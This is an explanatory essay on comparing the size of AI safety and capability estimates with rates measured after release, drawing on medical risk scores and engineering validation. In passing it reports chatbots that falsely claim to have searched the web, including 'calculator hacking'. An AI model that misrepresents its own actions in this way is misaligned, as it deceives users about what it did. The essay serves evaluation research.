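# Checking the size of AI capability and risk estimates against measured outcomes

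## What it means to check the size of an estimate

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The most familiar kind is a benchmark, which has a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and produces a single number, such as the share the system got right. Other evaluations count how often a chatbot gives advice that its developer forbids, or measure how long people take to do a task with and without AI help. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), some people use "evaluation" only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others include studies of what happens to users and society once the model is in service.

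Developers and governments want these numbers mostly for what they suggest about the world outside the test, such as how often a model will misbehave with real users, how much time it will save a programmer, or how much damage criminals could do with its help. A number like this is an estimate if it is stated before anyone knows the answer. Somebody may later measure the same quantity in use, in a trial or in records, and the result is the measured outcome. Checking the size of an estimate means finding how far it is from the measured outcome. Evaluators of AI systems often skip the second measurement. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes evaluation after release as often neglected, and lists as an open question how well tests before release predict risks and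 impacts afterwards.

### From a test score to an estimate

Generalizing from a benchmark score requires assumptions, even when the claim is only about similar questions. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

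A test score supports statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Predicting performance outside the test is harder, because it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

The gap can be large. OpenAI keeps a collection of real user prompts that led its earlier models to misbehave. On the prompts about sexual content, its model GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time. In ordinary use the rate of disallowed sexual content was 110.2 per 100,000 responses, or 0.11%, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The test score is some sixty times the rate in use, and nobody made a mistake: the prompts are hard on purpose. To turn such scores into estimates, Williams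 and colleagues took three earlier models, paired each one's test score with the rate later observed in use, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log(rate in use) = α · log(test score) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's score into the line and read off a predicted rate. They fitted a separate line for each type of misbehavior, so each line has two free parameters and rests on three points, which leaves very little to judge the fit by. (Their main method avoids this conversion by replaying past user conversations with the unreleased model.)

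Other quantities need other bridges. To estimate the time an assistant will save, an evaluator has to assume that the test tasks resemble the job, and that people will check and correct the output about as much as they did in the test. An estimate of expected damage usually comes from a risk model, a chain of quantities that the modeler multiplies together:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

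An evaluation typically provides evidence about only one factor in this chain, such as how much AI help raises the probability of success. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three factors is estimated at half its true value, the product is one eighth of its true value.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between performance in pre-release tests and in the real world. In one of its examples, from medicine, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This shows that a gap exists, but measuring its size requires a number for test performance and another for real-world performance.

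### Direction, ranking and magnitude

Suppose a chatbot falsely claims to have searched the web in 10 of every 100,000 responses. Before its developer releases two successors, A and B, the evaluation team makes three predictions. The first is that model A will make the false claim more often than the current chatbot, which is a direction. The second is that model A will make it more often than model B, which is a ranking. The third is that model A will make it in 15 of every 100,000 responses, which is a magnitude, meaning the size of a quantity in its own units.

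After release, the team counts 150 cases per 100,000 for A and 20 for B. The predicted direction and ranking were right, but the magnitude was wrong by a factor of ten. Checking only the direction and ranking would not have revealed this error.

The claims differ in how much they rule out. An estimate of "15" rules out almost every other value, so it takes much more knowledge to get right than "more than 10", which could mean 11 or 10,000. Williams and colleagues therefore treat closeness of rates as their most ambitious measure of success, and expect a method that achieves it to get directions right as well.

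A forecast that is close in size reliably gets the direction of change right only when the change is large compared with the forecast's error. For example, GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, up from 56.0 for the previous model, while the forecast was 36.5. The forecast was off by a factor of 1.7, which is respectable for such a rare event, but it implied a fall when the rate rose. It is therefore worth reporting accuracy on both size and direction.

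### Multiplicative error

The natural way to express a miss on a rate is as a ratio. Multiplicative error is the larger of estimate and outcome divided by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(estimate / outcome, outcome / estimate)

A perfect estimate has an error of 1x. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper by Williams and colleagues, gives an example in which the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and estimates of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 both have an error of 1.5x. The forecast for model A above, 15 against 150, has an error of 10x.

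For rare events, subtracting the forecast from the outcome hides the misses that matter. The harassment forecast was off by 26.9 cases per 100,000, and Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a similar amount, 33.5 per 100,000. That forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the outcome was 35.2, so anyone who had planned for the predicted number of incidents would have faced about 21 times as many.

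A rate of zero makes the ratio infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to every count and one to the number of responses, so that no cases in 100,000 responses becomes roughly 0.5 per 100,000.

It also doesn't account for chance. If the true rate is exactly 10 per 100,000 and someone inspects 100,000 responses, the count will fall between 7 and 13 only about three times in four. A perfect estimate can therefore easily show an error of 1.4x, and sometimes a larger one, by chance. With small counts, an error of 2x may mean very little, but an error of 21x is hard to explain by chance unless the counts are tiny.

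The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but they rarely matter equally for a safety decision. Underestimating the rate of harmful events by a factor of ten harms people, while overestimating it by the same factor wastes some precautions. A useful report of errors therefore states whether each estimate was too high or too low, and by what factor.

### Decisions that depend on the magnitude

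Many decisions can be made without knowing the size of a risk or capability. A company choosing between two models on safety alone only needs to know which is safer, and a team can tell whether a fix helped from the direction of the change.

A safety threshold requires more than a correct ranking. If a developer's rule forbids release above 50 cases per 100,000, model A passes on its estimated rate of 15, although its true rate of 150 is over the limit. Correctly ranking A as less safe than B doesn't prevent this error, because the rule compares each model with a fixed number rather than with other models.

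Weighing harms against benefits also requires knowing how large each is. At ten million responses a day, a rate of 15 false claims per 100,000 responses means 1,500 false claims daily, and a rate of 150 means 15,000. A benefit that easily outweighs the harm from 1,500 false claims may not outweigh the harm from 15,000.

Errors in size may matter most in insurance. An insurer sets a premium from the expected number of claims and their average cost, so if it expects only a tenth of the claims that occur, the premium covers about a tenth of the losses. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission to a NIST consultation, claims that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting and regulatory compliance. One submission is weak evidence of a trend, but anyone who uses scores in this way is relying on their size being right.

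### Four meanings of "calibration"

People who check numbers for a living all talk about calibration, and they mean different things by it.

The oldest sense of calibration is instrument calibration. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it in two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of measurement standards, with the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into measurement results. NIST calibrates tape measures this way in a 60-meter underground tunnel, and a chain of such comparisons ties a manufacturer's tape to the US standard for the meter. AI evaluators have no such measurement standard for a tendency to deceive, so they mostly have to compare their readings with what happens later.

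In engineering, calibrating a computer model means, in its simplest form, adjusting its parameters until its output agrees as well as possible with experimental data (Trucano, Swiler and colleagues, 2006, *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*). Often this means finding the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared differences between computed and measured data (Swiler and Trucano, *Calibration Under Uncertainty*). Fitting a line through three earlier models' scores is a small example. Because good agreement is expected after such fitting, engineers separate calibration from validation, in which they compare the model with measurements not used in the fitting.

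Probability calibration means that events happen about as often as predicted. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. Medical statisticians distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give sick patients higher risk scores than healthy ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict chronic kidney disease, sets a separate pass mark for each and requires a model to meet both on patients from a different source. Separate marks make sense because halving every patient's predicted risk would leave their ranking unchanged but make calibrated probabilities too low.

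Rate calibration is how closely predicted rates match the rates later observed, and it is the sense of calibration that matters most for the size of an estimate. It is closely related to probability calibration but easier to check in one respect. Many forecasts are needed to tell whether events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but even a single predicted rate can be compared with a count over thousands of responses. A language model's confidence in its own answers is a separate subject, because a chatbot's confidence could match its accuracy perfectly while its developer badly misjudges how often it misbehaves.

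### What a fair check needs

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an April 2024 essay by Chan for the research organization GovAI, was an early call for checks of this kind. It proposed "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees the results of some initial tests on a model and must predict how the model will do on a separate set of tests, without running them. A judge then runs the tests and grades the prediction. In Chan's main example, the judge is a regulator, and the developer answers yes or no to whether the model will succeed at each task. A developer who does little better than chance has shown that it does not understand how its own results generalize. Chan credits the post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* as a precursor.

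Chan was unsure that the exercise would be worth the effort, since a developer in doubt could simply run more tests. His example also doesn't fully check size, because the answers are yes or no and the outcome is the result of another test rather than of real use. His precautions still apply to checking the size of an estimate against real-world outcomes, but that check requires a few more.

The quantity has to be defined before the outcome is known. "How often the model deceives users" is too vague, because people can broaden or narrow its meaning afterward to fit the result. Williams and colleagues fixed a list of 20 types of misbehavior, a written grading instruction for each, and a window from 7 to 21 days after release. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

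The estimate must also stay fixed. Chan ensures this by keeping the predictor from running the test. Another way is to register the numbers publicly. Williams and colleagues registered theirs on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved their method and registered revised numbers on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They call these revised forecasts outcome-blinded, which is fair, but the forecasts are weaker than ones made before the release, and readers have to trust the team's account of who looked at what and when.

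An estimate and the outcome it is checked against need to be measured the same way. Suppose an automated grader produces the estimate, while the outcome is counted from user complaints. If only one in fifty users who encounter the problem complains, a perfect estimate will look fifty times too high. Using the same grader for both fixes this mismatch but doesn't correct the grader's own errors. If the grader misses half of all cases in both measurements, the ratio of estimate to outcome will still be right, but both rates will be half their true values.

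Whether an estimate's error counts as small depends on how well a naive baseline, such as "no change", would have done. If the rate barely moved, an estimate could be off by only 1.3x and still do worse than copying the previous figure, which might be off by 1.1x. The baseline takes no work, so an elaborate method that cannot beat it has not yet justified the extra effort. Chan suggests a human version of this baseline, a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

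Finally, the outcome must not have shaped the estimate. In the crudest case, someone tunes a method on some data and then reports its accuracy on the same data. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper on the statistics of deployed decision rules, recommends choosing the thresholds on one set of data, freezing them, and counting errors only on another. Milder cases are harder to avoid. After seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, Williams and colleagues found mistakes in the figures for both baselines they were comparing their method with. They had to correct the mistakes, and they labeled the corrected comparison as no longer blind.

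An estimate can also change the outcome it predicts, and registering the estimate doesn't prevent this. A developer who sees a high predicted rate may repair the model before release, and the estimate will then look too high even though it served its purpose. Or the developer may not release the model, leaving no outcome to measure. The estimates that get checked are therefore mostly for models that someone judged safe enough to release, and a good record on those models is weaker evidence about the ones where the estimate matters most.

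## Why a correct ranking or trend does not prove the numbers right

Suppose a developer releases four chatbots in turn, and they falsely claim to have searched the web at rates of 2, 6, 20 and 50 times per 100,000 responses. Before each release, an evaluation team predicted the rate, giving 20, 60, 200 and 500 for the four chatbots. The team predicted every rise and ranked the chatbots correctly, and a graph of its predictions against the outcomes forms a straight line. But every prediction was ten times too high, and the statistics that evaluators most often use to report agreement would still show a perfect match.

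### Why the correlation comes out perfect

The most common of these statistics is the Pearson correlation, r. For predictions x and outcomes y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and it reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Any rising straight line will do. If the team multiplies all its predictions by ten, every difference x − x̄ becomes ten times larger, so the top and the bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and r stays the same. If the team adds 1,000 to every prediction, the mean rises by 1,000 as well and the differences don't change at all.

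The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it contains even less information about size. Predictions of 1, 2, 3 and 900 would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the four outcomes above.

People compute R², the share of variation explained, in two ways. Some fit a line through the points and report how well the line fits, which gives an R² of 1 for the four chatbots. Others compare the squared errors of the unadjusted predictions with those from guessing the average outcome each time. This second R² is about −167 here, which does reveal the problem. A reader who sees only "R² = 1" has to find out which version was used.

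Correlation also depends on how widely the outcomes are spread. Suppose the true rates are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 per 100,000, and the predictions are 3, 3.3, 300 and 333. Each prediction is off by a factor of three, alternately too high and too low, yet the correlation between the logarithms is 0.90. With the same threefold errors on true rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation is about zero. Different kinds of chatbot misbehavior can differ in frequency by orders of magnitude, so a method that can only tell common kinds from rare ones will still correlate well with the outcomes. The correlation of 0.91 in the study by Williams and colleagues therefore does not by itself show that the predicted rates were close to the measured ones.

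### Average bias and slope

A constant factor is the simplest way to be wrong about size. Suppose a second team made predictions for the same four chatbots, and its errors grew with the rate:

| True rate per 100,000 | Tenfold forecast | Error | Stretched forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10x | 2 | 1x |
| 6 | 60 | 10x | 18 | 3x |
| 20 | 200 | 10x | 200 | 10x |
| 50 | 500 | 10x | 1,250 | 25x |

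Each number in the stretched forecast is half the square of the true rate. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so on logarithmic axes the points again form a straight line, and the correlation between the logarithms is exactly 1. Yet the forecast is exactly right for the first chatbot and 25 times too high for the last, so anyone who checked only the first would conclude that the forecast had no error.

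A forecast can also get the shape of a trend right and its size wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a quantity will double every seven months, and it doubles every four. Both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic plot, and their logarithms correlate perfectly. After two years, however, the quantity has grown 64-fold and the forecast 11-fold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 6. After four years, it is too low by a factor of about 35.

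Statisticians use two numbers to describe such misses. Calibration-in-the-large is a comparison of the average prediction with the average outcome. The tenfold forecast averages 195 per 100,000 and the outcomes average 19.5, so the average bias is a factor of ten. The calibration slope describes whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. For rates, one can find it by fitting the line

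log(outcome) = a + b · log(prediction)

in which b is the slope and its ideal value is 1. The tenfold forecast has a slope of 1, because a prediction twice as high goes with an outcome twice as high. The stretched forecast has a slope of 0.5, which means that its predictions are too extreme: where two of them differ by a factor of 100, the outcomes differ only by a factor of 10. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too moderate and lie too close together.

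Neither number is enough on its own. If the second team divided all its predictions by 18.8, its average prediction would match the average outcome exactly. But its prediction for the first chatbot would then be almost 19 times too low, and its prediction for the last chatbot would be 1.3 times too high. The averages would match only because the last chatbot misbehaves so much more often than the others that it largely determines both averages.

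In medicine each patient's outcome is a yes or a no, so statisticians fit the line to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), instead of to the logarithm of a rate. The two are nearly the same for small risks. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes how the predictions of a model with a slope below 1 can be too extreme. In its example, 75% of the patients given a risk close to 100% have the complication, and so do 25% of those given a risk close to zero. The same model may be reliable for patients whose predicted risk is in between.

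### One surgical risk score in several countries

Medical statisticians usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a model that predicts the risk of death, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the two risks matters, so a model that gives the patient who died a risk of 0.2% and the survivor 0.1% does as well as one that gives them 80% and 40%.

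The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, or SORT, shows how this works in practice. Researchers built it from the records of more than 16,000 patients in UK hospitals, and it predicts from six facts known before an operation whether the patient will die within 30 days. Under the formula that Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, reproduce, every patient starts with a score of −7.366. Risk factors add to it, for example 0.667 for cancer and 1.591 for an age of 80 or more, and the score then becomes a probability:

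risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A healthy patient under 65 who has a minor planned operation keeps the starting score, which means a risk of 0.06%. An 82-year-old with cancer and severe illness who needs an urgent operation scores −2.04, a risk of 11.5%. Lowering the starting score by 0.7 would roughly halve every small risk and leave the AUROC unchanged.

Campbell, Boyle and colleagues (2019), in *National risk prediction model for perioperative mortality in non‐cardiac surgery*, applied SORT to 360,140 patients who had operations in New Zealand in 2013 and 2014. SORT ranked the patients well, with an AUROC of 0.906, but its calibration was so poor, with a slope of 5.32, that the researchers judged it invalid for the country's surgical patients. On the usual definition, that slope would mean that the predicted risks were much too moderate, whereas Semenas and colleagues describe the New Zealand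 error as a large overestimate. The sizes were badly wrong on either description, but neither shows by what factor, and the slope doesn't mean that the risks were 5.32 times too high.

The tool did far better in Sweden. Semenas and colleagues tested it on 17,965 patients, 284 of whom died within 30 days, and found a slope of 1.04. The AUROC was 0.91, the same to two decimal places as in New Zealand. A hospital that knew only the AUROC could not have told whether the tool would perform as it did in Sweden or as it did in New Zealand.

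Even the Swedish tool underestimated risk by a factor of about 1.3, with an average predicted risk of 1.2% against a death rate of 1.6%. Semenas and colleagues consider it an oversimplification to compare averages, since the curve of predicted against observed risk looked almost ideal. But the tool predicted about 70 fewer deaths than the 284 that occurred, and chance would not easily produce a gap that large. The error is still modest by the standards of AI evaluations, where a forecast of a rare event that was off by a factor of 1.3 would be very good.

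One possible reason SORT failed in New Zealand is that the patients there were healthier. Of the five fitness classes anesthetists use, 63% were in the fittest, against 32% in the original UK data, and 0.7% died within 30 days, against 1.4%. The formula takes fitness into account, so a healthier population should not alone make it inaccurate. However, it adds nothing for either of the two fittest classes, and it treats minor, intermediate and major operations alike. If New Zealand's patients were mostly at the safer end of these broad groups, the formula would overestimate their risk. This can only be part of the explanation, and Semenas and colleagues also doubt that the mix of patients explains everything.

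Campbell and colleagues then built a new model, NZRISK, which adds sex and ethnicity, and tested it on the quarter of the data they had set aside. For deaths within a month, the slope fell from 5.32 to 1.12, while the AUROC rose only from 0.906 to 0.921. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would have seen little reason to build the new model.

Other surgical scores show the same pattern. P-POSSUM uses the same variables as an older score, POSSUM, but weights them differently. In the reviews that Bedford and colleagues summarize, the two scores had similar typical AUROCs (0.81 and 0.82), but the slope was 1.03 for P-POSSUM and 0.86 for POSSUM. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide to testing such models, says that when they do badly on new patients, the problem is more likely to be calibration than discrimination. Yet *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review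 of risk scores for heart surgery, reports that calibration is the measure most often left out of studies of machine-learning models in medicine.

### Test-takers and automated judges

AI evaluations also sometimes get a ranking right but the sizes wrong. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) wanted to express the difficulty of benchmark questions as the share of all living people who could answer them. Nobody has given the questions to a representative sample of humanity, so they used five language models to estimate the share. Each model received a question, a description of one group of people and that group's success rate, and then estimated the success rate of a larger group.

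The researchers first tested the models on ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions for which the results were known. The models had to estimate the success rate of all test-takers from the rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants. Their average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with the true rates. When the models then estimated how the whole world would do on the same questions, their estimates differed from the test-takers' results by an average of 17 to 34 points, yet the best correlations were still about 0.93.

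Some of the gap that Romero and colleagues call an error may be a correct adjustment. They seem to have compared the models' guesses about people worldwide with the results of people who took the test, mostly students, three quarters of them in the United States. The world as a whole would probably do worse. The correlation doesn't show how much worse, since it would be just as high whether the right adjustment were 5 points or 30.

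However, some of the estimates must be wrong. On questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, DeepSeek v3.1's guesses about the world were on average 13 points away from the students' results, and GPT-5 Chat's were 26 points away. The two sets of guesses must differ from each other by at least 12 points on average, so whatever the true rates are, at least one of the models misses them by an average of 6 points or more, even though both had correlations of 0.90 or higher.

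The average error also doesn't show whether a ranking is right. On a mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the models' average error was about 14 points in one group of countries and 15 in another. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.59 in the first group, which included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in the second, which included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. In the second group, the models' predictions were almost unrelated to which questions the children found hard.

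The same work includes a real example of a wrong slope. Romero and colleagues started from a scale of difficulty on which each step up was supposed to mean that one tenth as many people could answer. For questions that mainly demand forming new concepts, they plotted the average estimated difficulty at each level of the scale, and a straight line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. Its slope was 0.50 where the scale assumed 1, so each step really meant about a third as many people. Over four steps, the original scale would overstate the difference in success rates by a factor of 100. (The "real" success rates here are again language models' estimates, and the line rests on only a handful of averages, so the factor is rough.)

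The method that ranks results more accurately is sometimes worse at estimating their size. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compares two automated judges, which are language models that grade the work of other AI systems. The systems being graded shopped in a simulated online store, whose software computes a true score between 0 and 1 for how well each purchase matches the request. One judge used general, handwritten criteria. The other used a version of those criteria that a language model had revised repeatedly after seeing cases the judge got wrong.

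On 56 test cases, the judge with revised criteria ranked the purchases slightly better than the judge with general criteria (a Spearman correlation of 0.41 against 0.37), but its scores were further from the true ones (an average error of 0.34 against 0.29). This is probably because the revised criteria led to more decisive scores, such as 0.2 or 1.0, which helped separate good purchases from bad ones but overshot the true values.

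The difference in average error is statistically significant. Quinn and colleagues report no such test for the difference in ranking, and with 56 cases a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Neither judge was accurate. If the true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of only 0.25. Still, Quinn and colleagues sensibly conclude that the judge with revised criteria should be used to compare agents and not for its absolute scores.

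### From the right direction to a safety threshold

It is tempting to trust an evaluation's numbers because it has called the last few releases correctly. People seldom spell out the reasoning, but to get from there to "the new model is under the limit" they need something like this:

1. The evaluation gets the observed directions and rankings right.
2. An evaluation that gets these right captures the mechanism that produces the behavior.
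3. An evaluation that captures the mechanism gets the sizes right too.
4. So a developer can compare its numbers with a safety threshold.

Evaluations often get the direction of a change right, but this can be easy to do. Four releases give three changes, and a coin toss gets all three right one time in eight. If a behavior has become more common with every release, someone who always says "up" gets all of them right without running a test. A correct ranking of four chatbots is somewhat better evidence, though still modest, because a random ordering is correct only one time in 24.

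Correct directions are weaker evidence that a method has captured the mechanism, because a method can predict well from something that merely accompanies the outcome, or even from the outcome itself. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a machine-learning study, demonstrates this by deliberately giving the model a variable that recorded where a child felt pain. One of its possible values was "no pain", which reveals the outcome, so the model could rank the children perfectly without any information about their feet. The AUROC rose to exactly 1.000, while the highest figure the researchers considered defensible on the same data was about 0.96.

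AI evaluations can have subtler versions of this problem. Suppose a developer trains each new chatbot to refuse more requests. Harmful answers become rarer both on the test and in use, so the test is right about the direction of every change. But it may have measured little except how often the chatbots refuse. If the next chatbot refuses just as often but gives more harmful answers when it does reply, the test could miss the change.

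An evaluation can capture the mechanism and still give wrong numbers, because the form of the mechanism can be right while its constants are wrong. Someone who uses Earth's gravity to calculate how long a stone takes to fall on the Moon will correctly predict that it takes longer from a greater height and rank any number of heights, but every predicted time will be too short by a factor of about 2.5. SORT is a less exact example. Old age, cancer and urgent surgery make death more likely in both New Zealand and Britain, and the tool ranked New Zealand's patients well but gave them the wrong risks. Similarly, a risk model that multiplies attempts by success rate and damage can have a sensible structure but rely on a guess for the number of attempts that is off by a factor of ten.

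The conclusion about the threshold therefore needs further evidence of how far the evaluation's numbers have been from measured outcomes, preferably at rates close to the threshold. In the earlier example, the limit was 50 cases per 100,000 and the prediction was 15. If comparable predictions have never been more than three times too low, the true rate is probably below 45 and the model passes. If some have been ten times too low, the true rate could be 150. The evaluation's record on direction and ranking could be the same in both cases.

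### When a ranking is enough

A defender of rankings can accept all of this and still argue that errors in size matter less than they seem to. A developer choosing the safer of two models needs only their order, and a constant bias is easy to remove. If the first team counts how often one of its chatbots misbehaves, it will find that its prediction was ten times too high, and it can then divide the others by ten to get a perfect forecast. A forecast with the right average but a scrambled order would be harder to fix, so the defender concludes that the ranking is the hard part to get right and that the size can be corrected later.

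This is a good reply when one model is better on everything that matters. It doesn't cover decisions that depend on size, such as trading safety against usefulness or applying a release limit, unless correcting the estimates with a single measurement works.

Correcting with a single reference measurement works if every prediction is off by the same factor, meaning the slope is 1, but one measurement cannot show whether that is true. If the team checks the stretched forecast against only the first chatbot, it finds no error, and its prediction for the last stays 25 times too high. If it checks only the last chatbot and divides every prediction by 25, its prediction for the first becomes 25 times too low. The team needs at least two measurements, at well-separated rates, to see that the slope is wrong, and a third to test whether the relationship is a straight line.

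Correcting a model by a single number can help a good deal, even if some errors remain. *Postoperative mortality risk assessment in colorectal cancer*, a Dutch study of deaths after bowel cancer surgery, found that a model predicted an average risk of 2.2% when 1.6% of patients had died. The researchers lowered the model's starting score by 0.32, which divides the odds of death by about 1.4. The corrected model had a calibration slope of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but its predictions were still too high for patients with true risks between 5% and 30% and too low for those above 30%.

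The bias must also be the same where the correction is used as where it was measured. A hospital that took its reference measurement from the Swedish data would conclude that SORT's risks were too low and raise them by about a third. In New Zealand, where SORT's risks were already too high, this would have made them less accurate. Bias can also change over time. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred, which Bedford and colleagues attribute to changes in patients and treatments since its development. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point. AI models, their safeguards and their users change far faster than surgical methods, so a year-old correction factor deserves less trust for a chatbot than for a surgical risk score.

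Finally, the reference measurement has to be accurate, which is difficult when the event is rare. If the first team inspects 100,000 responses from its first chatbot and finds two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. The prediction was 20 per 100,000, so the correction factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 80. The team would get a much more precise factor from the last chatbot, which had 50 cases, but could apply it to the first chatbot only by assuming that the slope is 1.

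## How engineers compare a model's numbers with an experiment

Imprecise measurements also limit how well engineers can check computer simulations of ships, aircraft and reactors. In these simulations, a computer approximately solves equations, mostly for how air flows, heat spreads or metal bends. Over the past three decades, engineers have developed procedures for estimating a model's error and stating how precisely that error can be known.

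### Verification, validation and calibration

A simulation can go wrong because the computer solves the equations badly or because the equations describe the world badly. Verification checks the solution, and validation compares the results with measurements. Oberkampf and Trucano (2000), in *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, call verification a mathematics issue and validation primarily a physics issue. No model of a complex system is correct, so they object to the popular idea that validation shows a model to be correct. They use the US Department of Defense's definition, in which validation determines the degree to which a model represents the real world for its intended uses.

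Verification comes first, because otherwise a programming mistake could cancel out the error from a bad equation and make the model look accurate. *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology* (Freitas, 2010) divides verification into two tasks. One is code verification, in which engineers run the program on a problem whose exact answer they know. Few realistic problems have a known exact answer, so engineers often choose an answer, work backwards to a problem it solves, and check whether the program recovers it. The chosen answer doesn't have to be physically realistic, and unrealistic ones often test more of the program.

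In solution verification, engineers estimate the numerical error in a calculation whose exact answer they don't know. A typical simulation divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate result. With many methods, halving the grid spacing removes three quarters of the error. If one grid gives 109 and a grid with half the spacing gives 106, the drop of 3 is three quarters of the original error, so the second result is still about 1 too high and the exact solution is about 105.

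Data used to calibrate a model cannot also validate it, because fitting the parameters may have hidden the model's flaws. Suppose a model of a falling ball leaves out air resistance, which in reality keeps this light ball from ever falling faster than 10 meters per second. In an experiment the ball falls 4.3 meters in the first second, while the model predicts 4.9. An engineer can remove the mismatch by lowering the strength of gravity in the model from 9.81 to 8.55 meters per second squared. The model now fits the measurement perfectly. But for a fall of three seconds it predicts 38 meters, and the ball falls only 23. The false value of gravity made up for the missing air resistance at one second and at no other time. (Engineers call an error that comes from the form of a model, rather than its parameters, model discrepancy.)

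A model with as many adjustable parameters as there are measurements can usually fit every measurement, no matter how wrong the model is. Good agreement with the fitted data may therefore show only that the model is flexible. Roy and Oberkampf (2012) point out in *Validation* that calibration produces a modified model, and that someone still has to assess its accuracy when new data arrive.

Engineers who study vibrating structures often don't know how much the joints between parts flex, so they tune the joint values in their model until it matches a vibration test. Most of them called this "model validation". Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, consider the practice very effective but think "model calibration" is the more precise name.

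### From graphs to validation metrics

For a long time, engineers usually validated a simulation of fluid flow by plotting its results and the experimental data on the same graph. If the two generally agreed, they declared the model validated, and sometimes the whole computer program too. Oberkampf and Trucano object that such a graph usually leaves out the uncertainties in both the simulation and the experiment, gives little indication of how the agreement varies across conditions, and doesn't define "good" agreement. They add that even several good matches cannot validate a whole program, and they blame marketing and competition for many claims that a program has been validated.

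In *Measures of agreement between computation and experiment*, Oberkampf and Barone accept that graphs are valuable but call them "essentially qualitative". The scale of the axes can also make an error look small. On a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to a million, a prediction that is twice the measured value is about a twentieth of the axis's length away from it.

Oberkampf and Barone propose a validation metric, a computed measure of disagreement, that uses confidence intervals. The idea is easiest to see at a single test condition. An engineer repeats the experiment n times, averages the measurements and subtracts the average from the prediction. Another set of repeats would give a slightly different average, so the estimated error needs an interval around it. The textbook version is

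estimated error = (prediction − average measurement) ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements and t is a multiplier from statistical tables. Suppose the prediction is 105 and four measurements give 96, 99, 101 and 104. The estimated error is 5, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 10.4, so the prediction might be accurate or might be 10 too high. With sixteen measurements of the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to between 3.2 and 6.8, and the engineer could be fairly sure that the prediction was too high.

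Oberkampf and Barone extend the method to a range of conditions, such as different speeds or temperatures. One version interpolates between the measurements, and the other fits a curve to them. Oberkampf and Barone apply these metrics to three problems, including the breakdown of a heated foam and a rising plume of helium.

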